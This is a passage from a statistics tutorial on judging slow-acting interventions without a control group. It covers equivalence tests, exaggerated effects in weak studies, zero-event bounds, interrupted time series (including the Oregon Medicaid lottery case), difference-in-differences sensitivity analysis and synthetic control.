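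*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* (Lakens) gives an example in which researchers ask one group of people to carry heavy boxes and want to show that this doesn't alter their mood. They consider a difference of less than half a point on their scale too small to matter. With 15 people in each group, mood is 0.32 points lower among those who carried boxes, and the interval for this difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35. The study is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and differences larger than half a point. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.498 to −0.142, and the researchers could say that carrying boxes lowered people's mood, but by too little to matter.

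Suppose that 0.5% a year is the smallest trend worth having in the river. Even if the estimated trend were exactly zero, the evaluator would need almost 15 years of data before the interval around it fit between −0.5% and 0.5%, ruling out a worthwhile trend. To have a 90% chance of reaching that result when the true trend is zero, the evaluator would need about 23 years, as long as it takes to detect a trend of 0.5%. People who demand decades of evidence before calling a slow cleanup a success should therefore demand as much before calling it a failure.

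The verdict depends heavily on which effects the evaluator considers negligible. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (2005) proposes calling an animal population stable if it would take more than 20 years to halve or double at its current rate. A population could therefore lose almost half its numbers in two decades and still count as stable, which not every conservationist would accept. Only one of the paper's four amphibian populations showed significant evidence of a negligible trend. Amphibian numbers vary so much from year to year that even long records may not show whether a population is changing. *Long term amphibian monitoring at wetlands lacks power to detect population trends* draws on 24 years of continuous trapping.

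Equivalence testing also changes who benefits from a weak study. An ordinary test assumes that a polluted site is no different from clean ground, so a company that takes too few soil samples will probably find no significant difference. An equivalence test assumes the site is different until the data show otherwise, so a company with too few samples can't show that its site matches clean ground. *Estimating equivalence with quantile regression* (2011) applies such a test to arsenic in the soil of an old ammunition testing site.

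### Exaggerated effects in weak studies

When the noise is large compared with the true effect, an estimate has to be far too large to reach significance, and it may even point in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin (2014) therefore argue in *Beyond Power Calculations* that it is a mistake to find a significant result more impressive because it came from a weak study.

In the five-year study of our river, an estimated trend must exceed about 3% a year to count as significant. The true trend is 0.5% a year, so any significant estimate will be at least six times too large. Gelman and Carlin's formulas give an average exaggeration of about seven times, and an 18% chance that a significant result has the wrong sign, which would lead the evaluator to report that the cleanup was making the river dirtier. Significant estimates would still be almost three times too large on average after ten years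 of data, and less than 20% too large after twenty.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples also has a power of 6%. Psychologists reported that women's voting preferences in the 2012 US election differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Opinion polls moved by only 7 points during the whole campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were that large, a significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerate the difference almost tenfold on average.

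The same check is useful for policies. Chen and colleagues estimated that a policy in part of China had shortened lives by 5.5 years, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.2. By comparison, heavy smoking shortens life by about 8 years. Gelman and Carlin considered most of the interval implausible, and warned researchers against planning their next study around an effect of 5.5 years. If the real effect was much smaller, a study designed to detect 5.5 years would be too small, and any significant result from it would probably exaggerate the effect again.

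The calculation needs a believable guess at the true effect from outside the study, and a new kind of intervention may not have one. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) argues that these measures are of little help in designing a study or interpreting its results, and that they should mostly be kept for teaching. Among its recommended alternatives is reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. In our river that is 3% a year, and an evaluator can work it out without knowing the true trend. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman himself now sees the calculations as having mainly rhetorical value. That seems a fair description of their use here, since a reader who knows that a five-year study couldn't have reported a significant trend smaller than 3% a year will not take its estimate of 3.5%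 at face value.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

When an intervention aims to prevent rare events, such as accidents or surgical injuries, the evaluator may have no events to count. For surgeons who have never had a certain complication, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple rule in place of the tempting estimate of zero. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided *n* is more than 30.

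If a complication has probability *p* of occurring in each patient, independently of the others, then *n* patients in a row will avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/n. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, a surgeon would need about 3,000 operations without one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to software and calculates that an AI model with no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still have a harm rate of 0.57%.

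*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the limit to compare interventions, because it is deliberately pessimistic. Suppose a new operation has caused no injuries in 100 patients and an old one has caused 10 in 1,000. Comparing the new operation's upper limit of 3% with the old one's observed rate of 1% would wrongly suggest that the new one is three times as dangerous.

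The rule also applies only to a single kind of failure, chosen before looking at the results. If a surgeon lists dozens of possible complications, sees some of them, and applies 3/n to each of the others, the chance of setting at least one limit too low is more than 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits that allow for this.

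### How long a quiet period has to last

An evaluator tracking events over time can ask how often a quiet period would occur by chance. Suppose a factory has averaged one accident a month, at random times. Its managers introduce new safety rules, and two weeks pass without an accident.

If accidents happen independently at a steady average of one a month, the probability of none in *t* months is e^(−t). For half a month this is 61%, so most two-week periods would have been quiet without the new rules. The probability is 37% for one month and 14% for two. It falls to 5%, the usual threshold for calling chance an unlikely explanation, after three months. This is the same 3 as in the rule for surgeons, and it holds for any rate, so the quiet period has to last about three times the average gap between accidents. For an accident that used to happen once a year, that means three years.

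Three months may not be enough if the managers aren't sure of the old rate. Suppose "once a month" came from six accidents in the six months before the new rules. If the rate never changed, each of those accidents was equally likely to fall anywhere in the nine months ending with the quiet period. The chance that all six fell in the first six months is (6/9)^6, or 9%. The managers would need about four quiet months to get below 5%, and longer if accidents tend to cluster, since clusters leave longer gaps between them.

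A single accident during the wait doesn't show that the rules have failed. Rules that halved the accident rate would be well worth keeping, but they would produce three months without an accident only 22% of the time.

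## What else moves the outcome when there is no control

Without a control, an evaluator usually compares the outcome before and after the intervention. The difference includes the effects of anything else that changed, so the evaluator has to work out what else could have moved the outcome and whether it did.

### Rival explanations

Another event that affects the outcome may coincide with the intervention. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, give the example of a job training programme that begins just as the economy enters a recession. Employment falls, and anyone comparing employment before and after the programme began would blame the training.

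The outcome may already have been changing before the intervention began. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes an AI system that is launched while outcomes are already improving. Outcomes after the launch are worse than the earlier trend predicted, so the system's estimated effect is negative, but a simple before-and-after comparison would hide this.

Seasonal changes can also look like effects of an intervention. In the Detroit study of alcohol warnings, drinking rose in summer as well as at Christmas. Shadish and colleagues point out that if the law had started in February or September, the usual seasonal fall could have been mistaken for a result of the law. Weather causes the same problem, but irregularly. Less phosphorus washes off fields in a dry year, so a farm programme that starts in one will seem to work.

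Sometimes only the measurement changes. When Orlando Wilson took charge of the Chicago police, crime appeared to rise because he had changed how officers should classify it. In Detroit the women reported their own drinking, and publicity about the labels may have made them less willing to admit to it. An evaluator can often check such suspicions. After Canada reformed its sexual assault law in 1983, reports to the police began to rise steadily, and Roberts and Gebotys asked whether the law had brought in new kinds of case, such as charges by wives against their husbands, which were now possible. But cases in which the suspect was a husband or a woman rose by only 5%, far too little to explain the overall increase.

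The group being measured may also change. If a school brings in a strict new curriculum and its weakest pupils leave, the average mark will rise even if nobody has learned more. Baicker and Svoronos mention a tax that leads some firms to relocate, so the later figures cover a different group of firms. Where records allow, the evaluator can limit the comparison to those present throughout.

Finally, an earlier intervention may still be taking effect. Suppose that closing a factory will eventually cut the lake's pollution from 100 units to 50, and that the river replaces 5% of the lake's water each month. After two years, the level is down to about 65. If the local council then bans a detergent that never polluted the lake, the level will still fall to about 54 over the next two years. The council would see a 16% improvement after its ban, all of it due to the factory's closure.

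### Why a longer lag lets in more of them

A simple calculation supports Shadish and colleagues' warning about long lags. Suppose an event big enough to mimic the intervention's effect happens at random about once every ten years. The chance of at least one such event is under 1% during the waiting period if the effect should appear within a month, but 39% if it could appear at any time in the next five years.

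An evaluator can list the events that might have moved the outcome and check when each one happened. If the data are monthly and the effect is immediate, the list is short, because only events between the last reading before the intervention and the first one after it matter. For a slow effect, the list has to cover years and include gradual changes that have no specific date.

An uncertain lag also gives the evaluator too much freedom. Nobody knew how quickly bottles with warning labels reached Detroit's shelves, so the researchers had to decide when the effect could have begun. Shadish and colleagues warn that an evaluator can unintentionally pick the month with the biggest drop as the starting point, and any long series contains some drops due to chance.

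Holder and Wagenaar knew how quickly training had spread when they studied Oregon's compulsory course for people who serve alcohol. The state introduced it in December 1986 and had trained about 20% of servers by the end of 1987, 40% a year later and just over half by the end of 1989. They used the share of trained servers to represent the intervention, rather than treating the law as if it had trained everyone on its first day. Traffic accidents might still not track that share closely, because one trained server may achieve little in a bar where everyone else carries on as before.

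### Regression to the mean

People tend to intervene when things look unusually bad, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones. Suppose a city keeps an index of road injuries with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between one year and the next is 0.3. The city launches a safety campaign whenever the index reaches 130, and this year it does. Without any campaign, the expected value next year is

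mean + correlation × (this year − mean) = 100 + 0.3 × (130 − 100) = 109

The index should therefore fall by 21 points on its own. Part of a very bad year comes from causes that last, such as a dangerous junction, and part comes from temporary ones, such as an icy January. A correlation of 0.3 means that on average only 30% of the excess carries over to the next year. At a correlation of 0, we should expect the index to return to 100 whatever this year's figure, and the expected fall shrinks to nothing as the correlation rises to 1.

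Assuming the index follows a bell curve, there is a 93% chance that next year's value will be below 130, so a useless campaign would appear to work more than nine times in ten. Even a campaign that added 10 points to the index would be followed, on average, by a fall of 11. These figures are for a year exactly at the threshold of 130. Years that cross it average about 136, and the expected value the year after is 111, so the typical fall is nearer 25 points.

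A single reading from before the campaign can't reveal any of this. *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (Mathes, Röding and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the main weaknesses of simple before-and-after studies. With a long record, the city could estimate the mean and the correlation and judge the campaign against 109 instead of 130. It could also wait a year before acting, and most of the excess would probably be gone by then, but few city councils would want to defend that decision.

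### Projecting the old trend forward

With enough readings from before the intervention, an evaluator can estimate the existing trend, project it forward and compare the projection with what followed. This design is an interrupted time series, called "single" when it has no control series. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise.

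An existing upward trend can make a treatment that lowers an outcome appear to raise it. Shadish and colleagues illustrate this with a series that rises by 1 at each step, from 2 to 12 before a treatment and from 10 to 18 after it. The first value after the treatment is 10, when the old trend would have given 13, so the treatment lowered the outcome by 3, and the gap stays at 3 for the rest of the series. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the treatment raised the outcome by 7, because the average doubles from 7 to 14.

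The standard analysis fits two straight lines at once:

outcome(*t*) = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × after(*t*) + β₃ × since(*t*) + noise

The variable after(*t*) is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on, and since(*t*) counts the periods since the first reading after the intervention. The first two terms describe the trend before the intervention, and extending them past it gives the estimated counterfactual. The jump in level is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃, so the estimated effect *k* periods after that first reading is β₂ + β₃*k*. In the numerical example, β₁ is 1, β₂ is −3 and β₃ is 0.

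Interrupted time series analysis removes an existing trend, provided the trend is straight and would have continued. Extra terms can adjust for seasonal patterns, and a long baseline reduces the influence of one unusual year. But if a recession, a new way of recording the outcome or a change in the people measured coincides with the intervention, the estimated effect will include its influence. Mathes and colleagues stress that nobody can test the central assumption that the old trend would have continued. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) also calls this assumption strong and notes that adding a comparison series relaxes it.

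An intervention can also change the outcome before it begins. If smokers hear that a cigarette tax is coming, they may stock up, and the evaluator will then project forward a rise in sales that the tax itself caused.

Even if the assumption holds, the projection is uncertain, and more so the further ahead it goes. In the noisy river from the previous section, a cleanup lowers pollution by 0.5 units a year. If the evaluator has five years of monthly readings from before the cleanup, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 1.5 units a year. Projected another five years, the counterfactual has a standard error of about 12 units, while the cleanup has lowered pollution by 2.5 units. With twenty years of earlier readings, the counterfactual's standard error would still be about 3 units.

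Researchers often use a single time series because the intervention reached everyone. *Implementation of an AI-enabled multimodal emergency care system* evaluates a system in Anyang. For fairness, the system started in all three counties at once, which left no region for comparison. The researchers fitted level and slope terms to monthly outcomes, tested for seasonality, and checked how the results changed if they assumed the effect began three months late.

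Pennsylvania's 2004 cigarette tax rise shows how a slow effect looks in such an analysis. Mathes and colleagues use quarterly readings of smoking among 18- to 39-year-olds, 23 from before the rise and 29 from after it. The estimated immediate change was a fall of 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.9 to a rise of 1.5. The slope, which had been almost flat, changed by −0.27 points a quarter, a change clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimated reduction in smoking was about 1 point after one year and nearly 8 points by the end.

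Mathes and colleagues attribute the decline to the tax with fairly high confidence, because the original researchers had looked for other measures at the time and found none. That confidence seems too high, because most of the estimated effect built up over seven years, during which young adults could have had many other reasons to smoke less.

### A gradual effect mistaken for a jump

Many evaluators leave out the slope term and estimate a single jump, which assumes that the whole effect arrived at once. The estimated jump is close to the average effect over the whole follow-up. Suppose an effect builds evenly to 10 units over two years and then holds, and the baseline is flat and known exactly. An evaluator with 13 years of follow-up will estimate a jump of 9.3 units and credit the intervention with that much from the first month, although the true average effect over the first year was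 2.7 units.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating effects of health policy interventions using interrupted time-series analyses*, used simulated death rates to test what happens when a gradual policy is analysed as if it worked immediately. They generated 18-year monthly series based on deaths among men in Lithuania, and added a policy that took two years to reach full strength. In one version, the policy began in the fifth year and prevented 17 deaths per 100,000 people in its first 12 months. They analysed 1,000 such series with an equation that allowed only an immediate change in the death rate, and estimated 85 deaths prevented, five times the true figure. Also allowing the slope to change reduced the estimate to 58.

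The error depended on the length of follow-up. When the policy began in the 13th year, the slow build-up took up a larger share of the remaining record, and the jump-only estimate fell to 33. For the most effective policy tested, also starting in the 13th year, only 4% of the jump-only analyses produced a 95% interval that contained the true effect size, compared with 88% of analyses using an equation that matched the two-year build-up.

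Jiang and colleagues found that a different method was much less sensitive to this mistake. They fitted a model only to the years before the policy, forecast deaths for the next 12 months, and subtracted the actual deaths from the forecast. This method needs no assumption about how the effect builds up, and it gave an estimate of 16 deaths prevented, close to the true 17. But the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 77 extra deaths to 108 prevented. An evaluator could not have told from one such forecast whether the policy worked. Even the correct equation, fitted with 13 years of later data, gave a first-year interval from 11 extra deaths to 45 prevented.

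### The Oregon health insurance lottery

Simulations show what happens when an evaluator assumes the wrong shape for the effect. Researchers can test the design on real data by discarding the control group from a randomised experiment and checking whether a single time series gives the same answer. Baicker and Svoronos did this with an experiment in Oregon.

In 2008 Oregon had a limited number of places for uninsured adults in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 90,000 people joined a waiting list, and the state drew 30,000 names by lottery to decide who could apply. Researchers had records of every visit to 12 emergency departments in the Portland area from 2007 to 2009. The records covered 24,646 people on the list, of whom 9,626 had been drawn.

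Over roughly the next 19 months, people who lost the lottery averaged 1.022 emergency visits. Winning raised this by 0.101 visits, or about 10%. Many winners never enrolled, and for those who enrolled because they won, the estimated increase was 0.408 visits, or 40%.

Baicker and Svoronos then excluded the lottery losers. They divided the winners' visits into 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the lottery, and fitted the equation with level and slope terms. They also tried three variations to address the obvious objections.

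| Method | Estimated change in emergency visits per person |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | +0.101 |
| Simple before-and-after | +0.037 |
| Single time series | −0.280 |
| Single time series, adjusted for flu | −0.291 |
| Single time series, using the date when each group heard it had won | −0.228 |
| Single time series, treating the sign-up period separately | −0.069 |

In Oregon, a basic time series analysis would have led to the wrong conclusion that insurance cut emergency visits by more than a quarter, with a statistically significant result. Even the crude before-and-after comparison did better, since it at least showed an increase.

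The most likely cause is the way people joined the list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, two months before the first draw, and hospitals were probably encouraging uninsured emergency patients to apply. People who had just been to an emergency department were therefore more likely to be on the list, and the winners' visits cluster in the last five periods before the lottery. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job training in which people's earnings fell shortly before they enrolled, because losing a job led them to enrol. It is closely related to regression to the mean, since people enter the intervention when their outcome is temporarily extreme.

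A temporary extreme distorts a projected trend more than it distorts an average. The cluster slightly raised the winners' average before the lottery, which made the before-and-after estimate too small. It also tilted the fitted line upwards, and projecting that line implied that without insurance, visits would have risen by a third by September 2009. Actual visits stayed well below the projection, so insurance appeared to reduce them. Nearly 90% of this apparent reduction comes from the slope term, so the estimate moved further from the truth as the evaluation period grew longer. Calculated from the fitted lines, the reduction is only 0.03 visits per person over the first six months, but 0.28 over the full 19 months.

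Treating the sign-up period separately brought the estimate much closer to the experimental one, to a value that chance could explain. But it was still negative, so the cluster was probably not the only problem. When Baicker and Svoronos searched the series for sudden breaks, the strongest was at the start of sign-up, not at the lottery, and they found 11 breaks before the intervention began. Emergency visits fluctuate too much to follow a straight line for long. In yearly figures for the whole state from 2001 to 2010, they found a large and significant downward change in slope after 2008, but it disappeared when they added three more years of data.

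Oregon is only one case, and a difficult one for a single-series design. A careful analyst who knew how people had joined the list might have refused to use the design, and Baicker and Svoronos advise against it whenever the outcome influences who takes part. The usual precautions also failed to expose the error, which is more worrying. Evaluators often repeat an analysis with different adjustments and trust the result more if it stays the same. In Oregon, all four versions gave the same wrong sign because they relied on the same poor baseline.

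### When a single series can be trusted

In March 1974 the telephone company Cincinnati Bell began charging 20 cents for each call to local directory assistance. Calls dropped immediately and sharply. Shadish and colleagues consider this series, with 180 observations going back to 1962, nearly ideal. Call volume had been high for many years, so regression to the mean can't explain the drop. The makeup of the customer base did not suddenly change that month, and it is hard to think of another event that could have had such a large effect at exactly that time.

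When an intervention causes a sudden, large drop, the evaluator hardly needs the projection, because any plausible continuation of the old series would lie far above the new readings. A slow effect, by contrast, is hard to distinguish from noise at first, and by the time it is large, the counterfactual depends on a long projection.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. They reanalysed nine comparisons from eight trials that had randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes, each time leaving out the control group. In eight of the nine, the 95% interval from the series without a control overlapped the interval from the original trial.

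In the clearest case, Wright and colleagues tested an electronic alert that told doctors when a patient's known problem was missing from the medical record. Doctors immediately began recording far more problems, and every method gave a similar estimate. The time series also showed the effect fading, probably because the doctors had worked through a backlog. The usual analysis of a trial would not have shown this decline because it averages over the whole period.

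But overlapping intervals are a lenient test of agreement. In a trial of specialist chest pain units, the conventional analysis estimated that the units raised hospital admissions by 1.5 percentage points, while the single series showed a fall of 5.2 points. This counts as agreement because the two intervals overlapped. The trial analysis may have been wrong, since it ignored existing trends, and a time series that included the control hospitals also showed a fall. In most of the other comparisons, the series were so short and noisy that their intervals would have overlapped with almost any estimate. Only four of the eight trials had at least six readings on each side of the intervention, which Fretheim and colleagues regard as the minimum for a reliable result.

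Other advice on the number of readings varies widely. Mathes and colleagues set a minimum of three on each side of the intervention, though they say studies usually need more. Baicker and Svoronos consider 12 good practice, and Shadish and colleagues report that most textbooks suggest about 100 in total. The right number depends on how noisy and persistent the series is. Baicker and Svoronos argue that a stable baseline matters as much as a long one, and propose checking it for breaks before trusting any projection. They also suspect the design is safer for a change within one hospital than for a national policy, because the evaluator is more likely to know what else was happening.

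But knowing the setting well may not be enough. Foy and colleagues ran a trial in English general practices, adding short educational messages about diabetes to doctors' laboratory reports. In the practices that received the messages, the share of test results meeting a blood sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. With 24 baseline readings, anyone looking at these practices alone would have concluded that the messages worked. But the decline stopped at the same time in the practices that received no messages. Fretheim and colleagues could find no explanation for this, and they doubt that anyone could have predicted which of the trials would need its control group.

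## Designs that make up for a missing control

In the English diabetes trial, a control group kept researchers from drawing a false conclusion. Evaluators who can't randomise can often find a partial substitute, such as a neighbouring river or a group of other regions. Otherwise, they can look at outcomes the intervention shouldn't affect, or simulate what would have happened without it. Each substitute rests on assumptions, most of which become harder to believe as the wait gets longer.

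### Paired sites

The strongest substitute is usually a similar site that the evaluator began measuring before the intervention. River researchers call this a paired watershed design, where a watershed is the land that drains to one point on a river. The NCSU Water Quality Group (2016) at North Carolina State University describes how researchers choose two watersheds with similar location and land use and measure the water leaving each. They first compare the two during a calibration period, typically at least two years. Then farmers in one watershed change their practices while those in the other continue as before.

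Suppose that during calibration, nitrate in the treated river averaged 1 unit plus 1.2 times the level in the control river. After the new practices begin, the control river averages 5 units, so without them the treated river should average 7. It averages 6, so the estimated effect is a fall of 1 unit. EPA's *Problem 7* (2016), a worked example of the design, uses analysis of covariance, which fits a line relating the two watersheds in each period and tests whether the lines differ. The rivers can have quite different pollution levels as long as the relationship between them is stable.

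A control river also removes much of the noise, because the same storms affect both rivers. In the earlier noise example, a cleanup lowers pollution by 0.5 units a year, the readings scatter by 10 units, and detecting the trend takes 23.4 years. If a control river's readings have a correlation of 0.9 with the treated river's, using them to predict the treated river's readings and subtracting the predictions reduces the scatter to 4.4 units. The detection time then falls to about 13.5 years, provided the remaining noise is no more persistent than before.

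A short calibration period permanently limits what a study can detect. With two years of monthly readings, the estimated starting relationship between these two rivers has a standard error of about 1.5 units, and later data can't reduce it. A change would have to reach about 3 units to be significant, which would take six years at 0.5 units a year, even with perfect measurements after calibration.

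The relationship may also shift for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Rethinking Paired-Catchment Studies*, a paper on streamflow changes, points out that with only one control, nobody can tell whether the relationship has stayed stable. It proposes comparing untreated catchments with each other. Changes between them can't be treatment effects, so the spread of those changes shows how large an apparent effect must be before we should believe it. If the effect is slow, the relationship has to hold for decades, and the farmers in the control watershed have to do without the new practices all that time.

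### Difference-in-differences

Often the evaluator has too few early readings to work out how two sites are related. The evaluator can instead make the simpler assumption that both would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. This requires only four numbers, as in this invented example.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated river | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Control river | 8 | 6 | −2 |

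effect = (7 − 10) − (6 − 8) = −1

A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the cleanup cut pollution by 3 units. Comparing the two rivers only after the cleanup would suggest that it raised pollution by 1 unit, because the treated river was dirtier to begin with. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap between the rivers and any change that affects both equally.

The assumption that the treated river would also have fallen by 2 units is called parallel trends, and it depends on the scale of measurement. The control river fell by 25%. If the treated river would also have fallen by 25% without the cleanup, it would have reached 7.5 units, so the cleanup's effect was only half a unit. The choice of scale matters more over a longer period. If the control river eventually falls to 2 units, then without the cleanup the treated river would have fallen to 4 units, assuming both rivers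 fall by the same amount, or 2.5, assuming they fall by the same percentage.

A poorly matched control can add noise. If a treated river and its control are equally noisy and the correlation between them is below 0.5, the difference between them varies more than the treated river alone.

Evaluators usually check for parallel trends by testing whether the two sites moved together before the intervention. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, warn that such tests may have too little power to detect differences that matter. Passing one is therefore weak evidence, just as a non-significant result doesn't show that a cleanup failed. If an undetected difference biases the estimate by one standard error, a supposed 95% confidence interval contains the true effect 83% of the time. If the bias is two standard errors, the interval contains it 48% of the time.

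### How unequal would the trends have to be?

Rather than assume that the trends were parallel, an evaluator can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the verdict. Rambachan and Roth divide the estimate into two parts:

estimated difference(*t*) = effect(*t*) + drift(*t*)

The drift is how far the gap between the treated and control sites would have moved by time *t* without the intervention. Nobody can observe it after the intervention starts, but beforehand there is no effect, so any movement in the gap is drift or noise. Rambachan and Roth use the earlier drift to limit the later drift. One version of their rule is

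|drift(*t* + 1) − drift(*t*)| ≤ M̄ × largest earlier change in the gap from one period to the next

Setting M̄ to 0 assumes exactly parallel trends, while setting it to 1 allows the gap to move in each period by as much as it ever did before the intervention. The evaluator raises M̄ until the range of possible effects includes zero. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), for example, reports results for values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

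The rule limits drift in each period, but drift can accumulate. In the worst case, the gap moves by the maximum in the same direction every year, so the possible error after ten years is ten times the possible error after one. Suppose the gap between two rivers never moved by more than 0.4 units a year before a cleanup. The table shows the M̄ at which a verdict fails for two kinds of effect, ignoring noise in the readings.

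| Years since the cleanup | Possible drift if M̄ = 1 | M̄ that overturns an immediate effect of 3 units | M̄ that overturns an effect growing by 0.5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

An evaluator can and should make a claim about the immediate effect after one year, when that claim is already very secure. Waiting longer helps separate the slow effect from noise, but it never makes the verdict on that effect more robust to drift, because the possible drift grows as fast as the effect. If the effect levels off, the possible drift keeps growing and the verdict becomes steadily less secure.

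When evaluators are more worried about smooth, long-run differences between sites than about sudden shocks, Rambachan and Roth suggest limiting how much the slope of the drift can change from one period to the next. If the limit is *M* and the gap was steady before the intervention, the drift after *t* periods could be as large as *M* × *t*(*t* + 1)/2. With yearly periods, this is *M* after one year, 15*M* after five and 55*M* after ten. Under this limit, the verdict on the slow effect in the table becomes less secure every year. It fails at *M* = 0.5 after one year but at only 0.09 after ten.

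The evaluator has to judge which values of M̄ are plausible. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when the periods before and after the intervention are similar in length. Studies of slow effects often have a short baseline and a long follow-up. A higher M̄ seems sensible in such cases, because the largest shock in three years is probably smaller than the largest in the next fifteen. The earlier drift is also uncertain, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that the method's intervals tend to widen when evaluators know less about that drift.

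*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, an online tutorial, applies the method to US states that expanded Medicaid in 2014. The estimated effect holds until M̄ is between 1.5 and 2, so a sceptic would have to argue that something other than the expansion disturbed the trends at least one and a half times as much as anything in the earlier data. As the tutorial acknowledges, this doesn't show that the trends were parallel.

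*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) objects that this kind of analysis can make a result look robust when another reasonable assumption would overturn it. Suppose two groups followed the same trend before an intervention, and the control group departed from it afterwards. Difference-in-differences assumes that the treated group would also have departed from it without the intervention, whereas a single interrupted time series assumes that the treated group would have stayed on it. The two methods give different estimates, but the bounds stay narrow because the groups did not drift apart in the earlier data. *Beyond Pretrends* proposes widening the bounds in such cases.

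The warning is useful, but the control practices in the diabetes trial also departed from their trend, and they gave the right answer. A control group may change course because of the very event that the evaluator needs to account for. Randomisation gave a reason to trust the control practices in that trial. An evaluator who picked the control group by hand has less reason to trust it, and should report both answers.

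### Building a control from several places

When no single untreated place resembles the treated one, synthetic control compares the treated place with a weighted average of several untreated places. The weights are chosen so that the average tracks the treated place as closely as possible before the intervention.

Suppose a region taxes sugary drinks, and its residents had been drinking an average of 50 litres a year each. Two untaxed regions averaged 40 and 65 litres. Weighting them 0.6 and 0.4 creates a synthetic region that averages 50 litres, and in this example the same weights also reproduce the taxed region's consumption in each earlier year. After the tax, the two untaxed regions average 38 and 60 litres, so the synthetic region averages 46.8. The taxed region averages 44, so the estimated effect of the tax is a fall of 2.8 litres a year per person.

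The evaluator has to assume that weights that worked in the past will keep working. A close match over many years is good evidence for this, but one over only a few years may be luck, because with enough regions to choose from, some combination will fit almost any short series.

To judge whether 2.8 litres is a large gap, the evaluator can repeat the calculation for each untaxed region as if it had introduced the tax. If the real gap is the largest of 20, this would happen by luck about 1 time in 20, provided the taxed region was otherwise no more likely than the others to have a large gap. With only ten regions, even the largest gap could not meet the usual 5% threshold.

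The false gaps tend to widen over the years as regions diverge, and a slow effect has to grow larger than these gaps to stand out. Some untaxed regions may also introduce their own tax, and the evaluator will then have to drop them from the comparison.

### Staggered starts

If an intervention will eventually reach everyone, places that start later can serve as controls for those that start earlier. Staggered starts also make coincidences less of a problem. A recession might hit one town just as it starts a training programme, but if ten towns start at different times, separate recessions are unlikely to hit each of them just as it starts.

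The order in which places start the intervention should not depend on the outcome. If the worst places go first, they will tend to improve even without the intervention, through regression to the mean.

Using an area already in the programme as a control can hide a slow effect. Suppose pollution in two catchments would stay at 100 units without a programme, and the programme lowers it by 2 units a year. The northern catchment starts at the beginning of year 1 and the southern one at the beginning of year 4. During years 4 to 6, pollution falls by 6 units in both catchments, because the effect is still growing in the north. Using the northern catchment as the control would therefore suggest that the programme did nothing in the south.

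Conventional regressions for staggered programmes can mix such comparisons with sound ones. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, as Rambachan and Roth describe it, compares places that have started only with places that have not yet started. In the example, comparing the catchments during years 1 to 3 gives the correct effect of 6 units. After that, no untreated catchment is left. The design can therefore follow effects for no longer than the gap between the first and last starts. If a programme takes ten years to work, some places would need to wait more than ten years to start.

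### Outcomes and dates that should show nothing

An evaluator without a comparison site can check an outcome that the intervention should not affect but that other possible causes of the change would. Statisticians call this a negative-control outcome. For example, fencing cattle out of a stream should reduce faecal bacteria but not road salt. If both fall by the same percentage, rain has probably diluted the stream.

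The same rival causes need to affect both outcomes. Measuring road salt, for example, would not show that a farmer upstream had sold his cattle. A negative control can also appear unchanged only because the data are too noisy, so the evaluator needs to show that a worrying change would have been detectable. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues use a variable of this kind to correct the estimate itself, an approach Rambachan and Roth list among the alternatives to assuming parallel trends.

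Over a long period, it becomes harder to find an outcome that the intervention does not affect. A drunk-driving law should have little immediate effect on crashes at eight in the morning, when few drivers are drunk. After ten years, the law may have changed how people travel at every hour.

The evaluator can also repeat the analysis as if the intervention had begun on an earlier date, when nothing happened. If the analysis shows an effect there, the method can't be trusted on the real date either. Trying many false dates shows how often the method produces an estimate of a given size when there is no effect.

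When an effect is slow, an evaluator can test only a few false intervention dates, because each one needs as long a follow-up as the real date. Suppose the evaluator has ten years of monthly readings from before the intervention and needs three years to fit a trend. If the effect should appear within a month, there are 84 possible false dates. If it takes five years, there are 25, and their follow-up periods overlap so much that they amount to little more than one independent test.

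### Adjusting for known drivers

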